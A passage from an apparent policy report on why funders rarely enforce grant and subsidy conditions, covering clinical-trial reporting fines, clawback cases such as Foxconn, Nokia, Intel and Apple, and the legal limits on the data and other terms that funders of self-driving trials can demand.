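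The penalties for unreported clinical trials are simpler, but enforcement has been similarly weak. A 2007 law lets the FDA fine those responsible up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, if they fail to post required results. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years later. By 2025 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had fined nobody. The two October 2026 letters mentioned earlier were still only warnings.

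Oxford researchers found in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials covered by the law had reported on time, although about 64% had reported eventually. Warnings seem to work when the FDA sends them, since most sponsors that receive a preliminary letter then file. Funders of AI trials therefore have a good reason to send an automatic letter the day after a report is due.

Research funders have also been slow to deny new funding to those who break their conditions. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that about half of a sample of 72 trials that NIH ran or funded had reported their results late or not at all. NIH kept funding new work by some of those responsible.

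Governments seldom publish totals for the business subsidies they recover, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases.

| Case | Had the government already paid? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn factory, Wisconsin | Not the main tax credits | The state refused credits in 2020 because the company had not built the promised factory, then agreed a much smaller deal |
| Nokia factory in Bochum, Germany | Yes | After the factory closed in 2008, the state sought about €60 million and settled for €20 million |
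| Intel chip factories, United States | In part | In 2025 the government took shares in the company and gave up its clawback rights over $2.2 billion of grants |
| Apple's tax treatment in Ireland | Yes, through low tax bills | The European Commission ordered recovery of €13 billion in 2016, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024 |

Wisconsin could enforce its terms by declining to pay, as Britain did with Britishvolt. With Nokia, the funder had to negotiate after the jobs had gone. With Intel, the government exchanged its clawback rights for something it preferred, so a change of policy may undo even a well-written clause. The Apple case shows that a government can recover a very large sum when the recipient can pay and an outside body insists, although that case concerned unlawful aid rather than a broken grant condition.

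### Why is enforcement weak?

The shortage of staff is well documented. The federal audit found that the SMART programme's team of four had not analysed the reports it received. But even NIH, one of the world's largest research funders, kept paying people who had not reported, so more staff will not help unless someone is responsible for checking reports.

Funders could use part of the grants to pay for checking data from every project. In the 2022 British competition, each project had to pay 3% of its grant to Zenzic, an organisation that helps to coordinate the self-driving industry. That would come to £1.2 million on the £40 million available. Zenzic provided market insights and support, not enforcement, but a levy of the same size could pay for a small team to check the data.

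Vague measures weakened the American self-driving grants, where "near real time" could mean months, and missing baselines caused similar trouble in English health pilots. Innovate UK can suspend a grant if progress is unsatisfactory "in the opinion of Innovate UK". This wording gives officials flexibility, but a company can dispute their judgment. Precise terms do not guarantee enforcement. The trial-reporting law sets a date and names a website, which makes a breach easy to see, but the FDA had still not fined anyone by 2025.

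It is harder to show that officials neglect enforcement because they get more credit for announcing awards. The SMART team's focus on making awards fits that explanation. So do Innovate UK's terms, which require recipients to acknowledge its funding in all communications and display its logo prominently, but contain no general duty to publish trial results. Neither example establishes the officials' motives, and a team under pressure to spend its budget before a deadline would behave similarly.

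There is stronger evidence that fear of losing investment discourages enforcement. Ireland went to court to avoid collecting the €13 billion from Apple. It maintained that it had given the company no special treatment, but it also had an interest in reassuring other multinationals. Bulfone and colleagues argue that sanctions depend on a state's ability to withdraw support when a firm underperforms. A city that has advertised its driverless shuttle and has no other supplier would struggle to do so.

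NIH's experience suggests the fear that conditions will drive companies away is sometimes justified. In 1989 it began asking companies that collaborated with its scientists to price the resulting products reasonably. NIH dropped the clause in 1995, saying it had driven companies away, and the number of agreements then rose sharply. Part of the rise came from a new type of agreement for sharing research materials, so the raw figures probably overstate the damage the clause did. Price limits also threaten a company's profits more directly than a duty to share crash records does.

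Some clawbacks fail because the company is insolvent, but that doesn't explain why funders neglect their other tools. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, and lost most of the money. Innovate UK and the Catapult both list insolvency among the events that can lead to repayment, but by then other creditors are competing for whatever remains. A holdback avoids this problem because the funder hasn't yet paid out the money. But it doesn't produce the data, so regular data deliveries during the trial matter more when the company is a fragile start-up.

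### What the law lets a funder demand

A grant is not always a contract. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Standard Terms and Conditions* for one British programme, the two sides confirm that they "do not intend to create contractual relations". The department can still stop paying, but it would probably struggle to get a court to order delivery of a missing dataset. A funder that wants to be able to seek such an order should sign a separate contract for the data.

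If the agreement is a contract, English courts will not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the funder's legitimate interest. A £900,000 fine for a late spreadsheet might therefore be unenforceable. A £900,000 payment due when the funder accepts the full dataset is safer, because it pays for something the company has agreed to supply.

Funders also have limited freedom to change the terms after the award. Innovate UK reserves the right to alter its conditions unilaterally at any time. But public bodies have to act fairly, and a company told halfway through a trial to hand over all its video could challenge the demand or abandon the project. The power is safer to use for small changes, such as a new file format.

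American constitutional law limits conditions that reach beyond the funded activity. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the grant to control what recipients said outside the programme. It should therefore be able to require crash records from a shuttle it funds, but it could not ban the operator from criticising the regulator. When the recipient is a state, the court also requires Congress to make the conditions clear in advance, so a vague data clause is open to legal challenge as well as hard to monitor.

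Trade and subsidy rules also limit which conditions funders can set. The American self-driving grants came with a buy-American rule. But the EU exemption does not cover aid that depends on using domestic products, and the 2022 British competition excluded projects that depended on domestic inputs. A British or European funder that wants local benefits from a trial can more safely ask for local testing, training or access to data.
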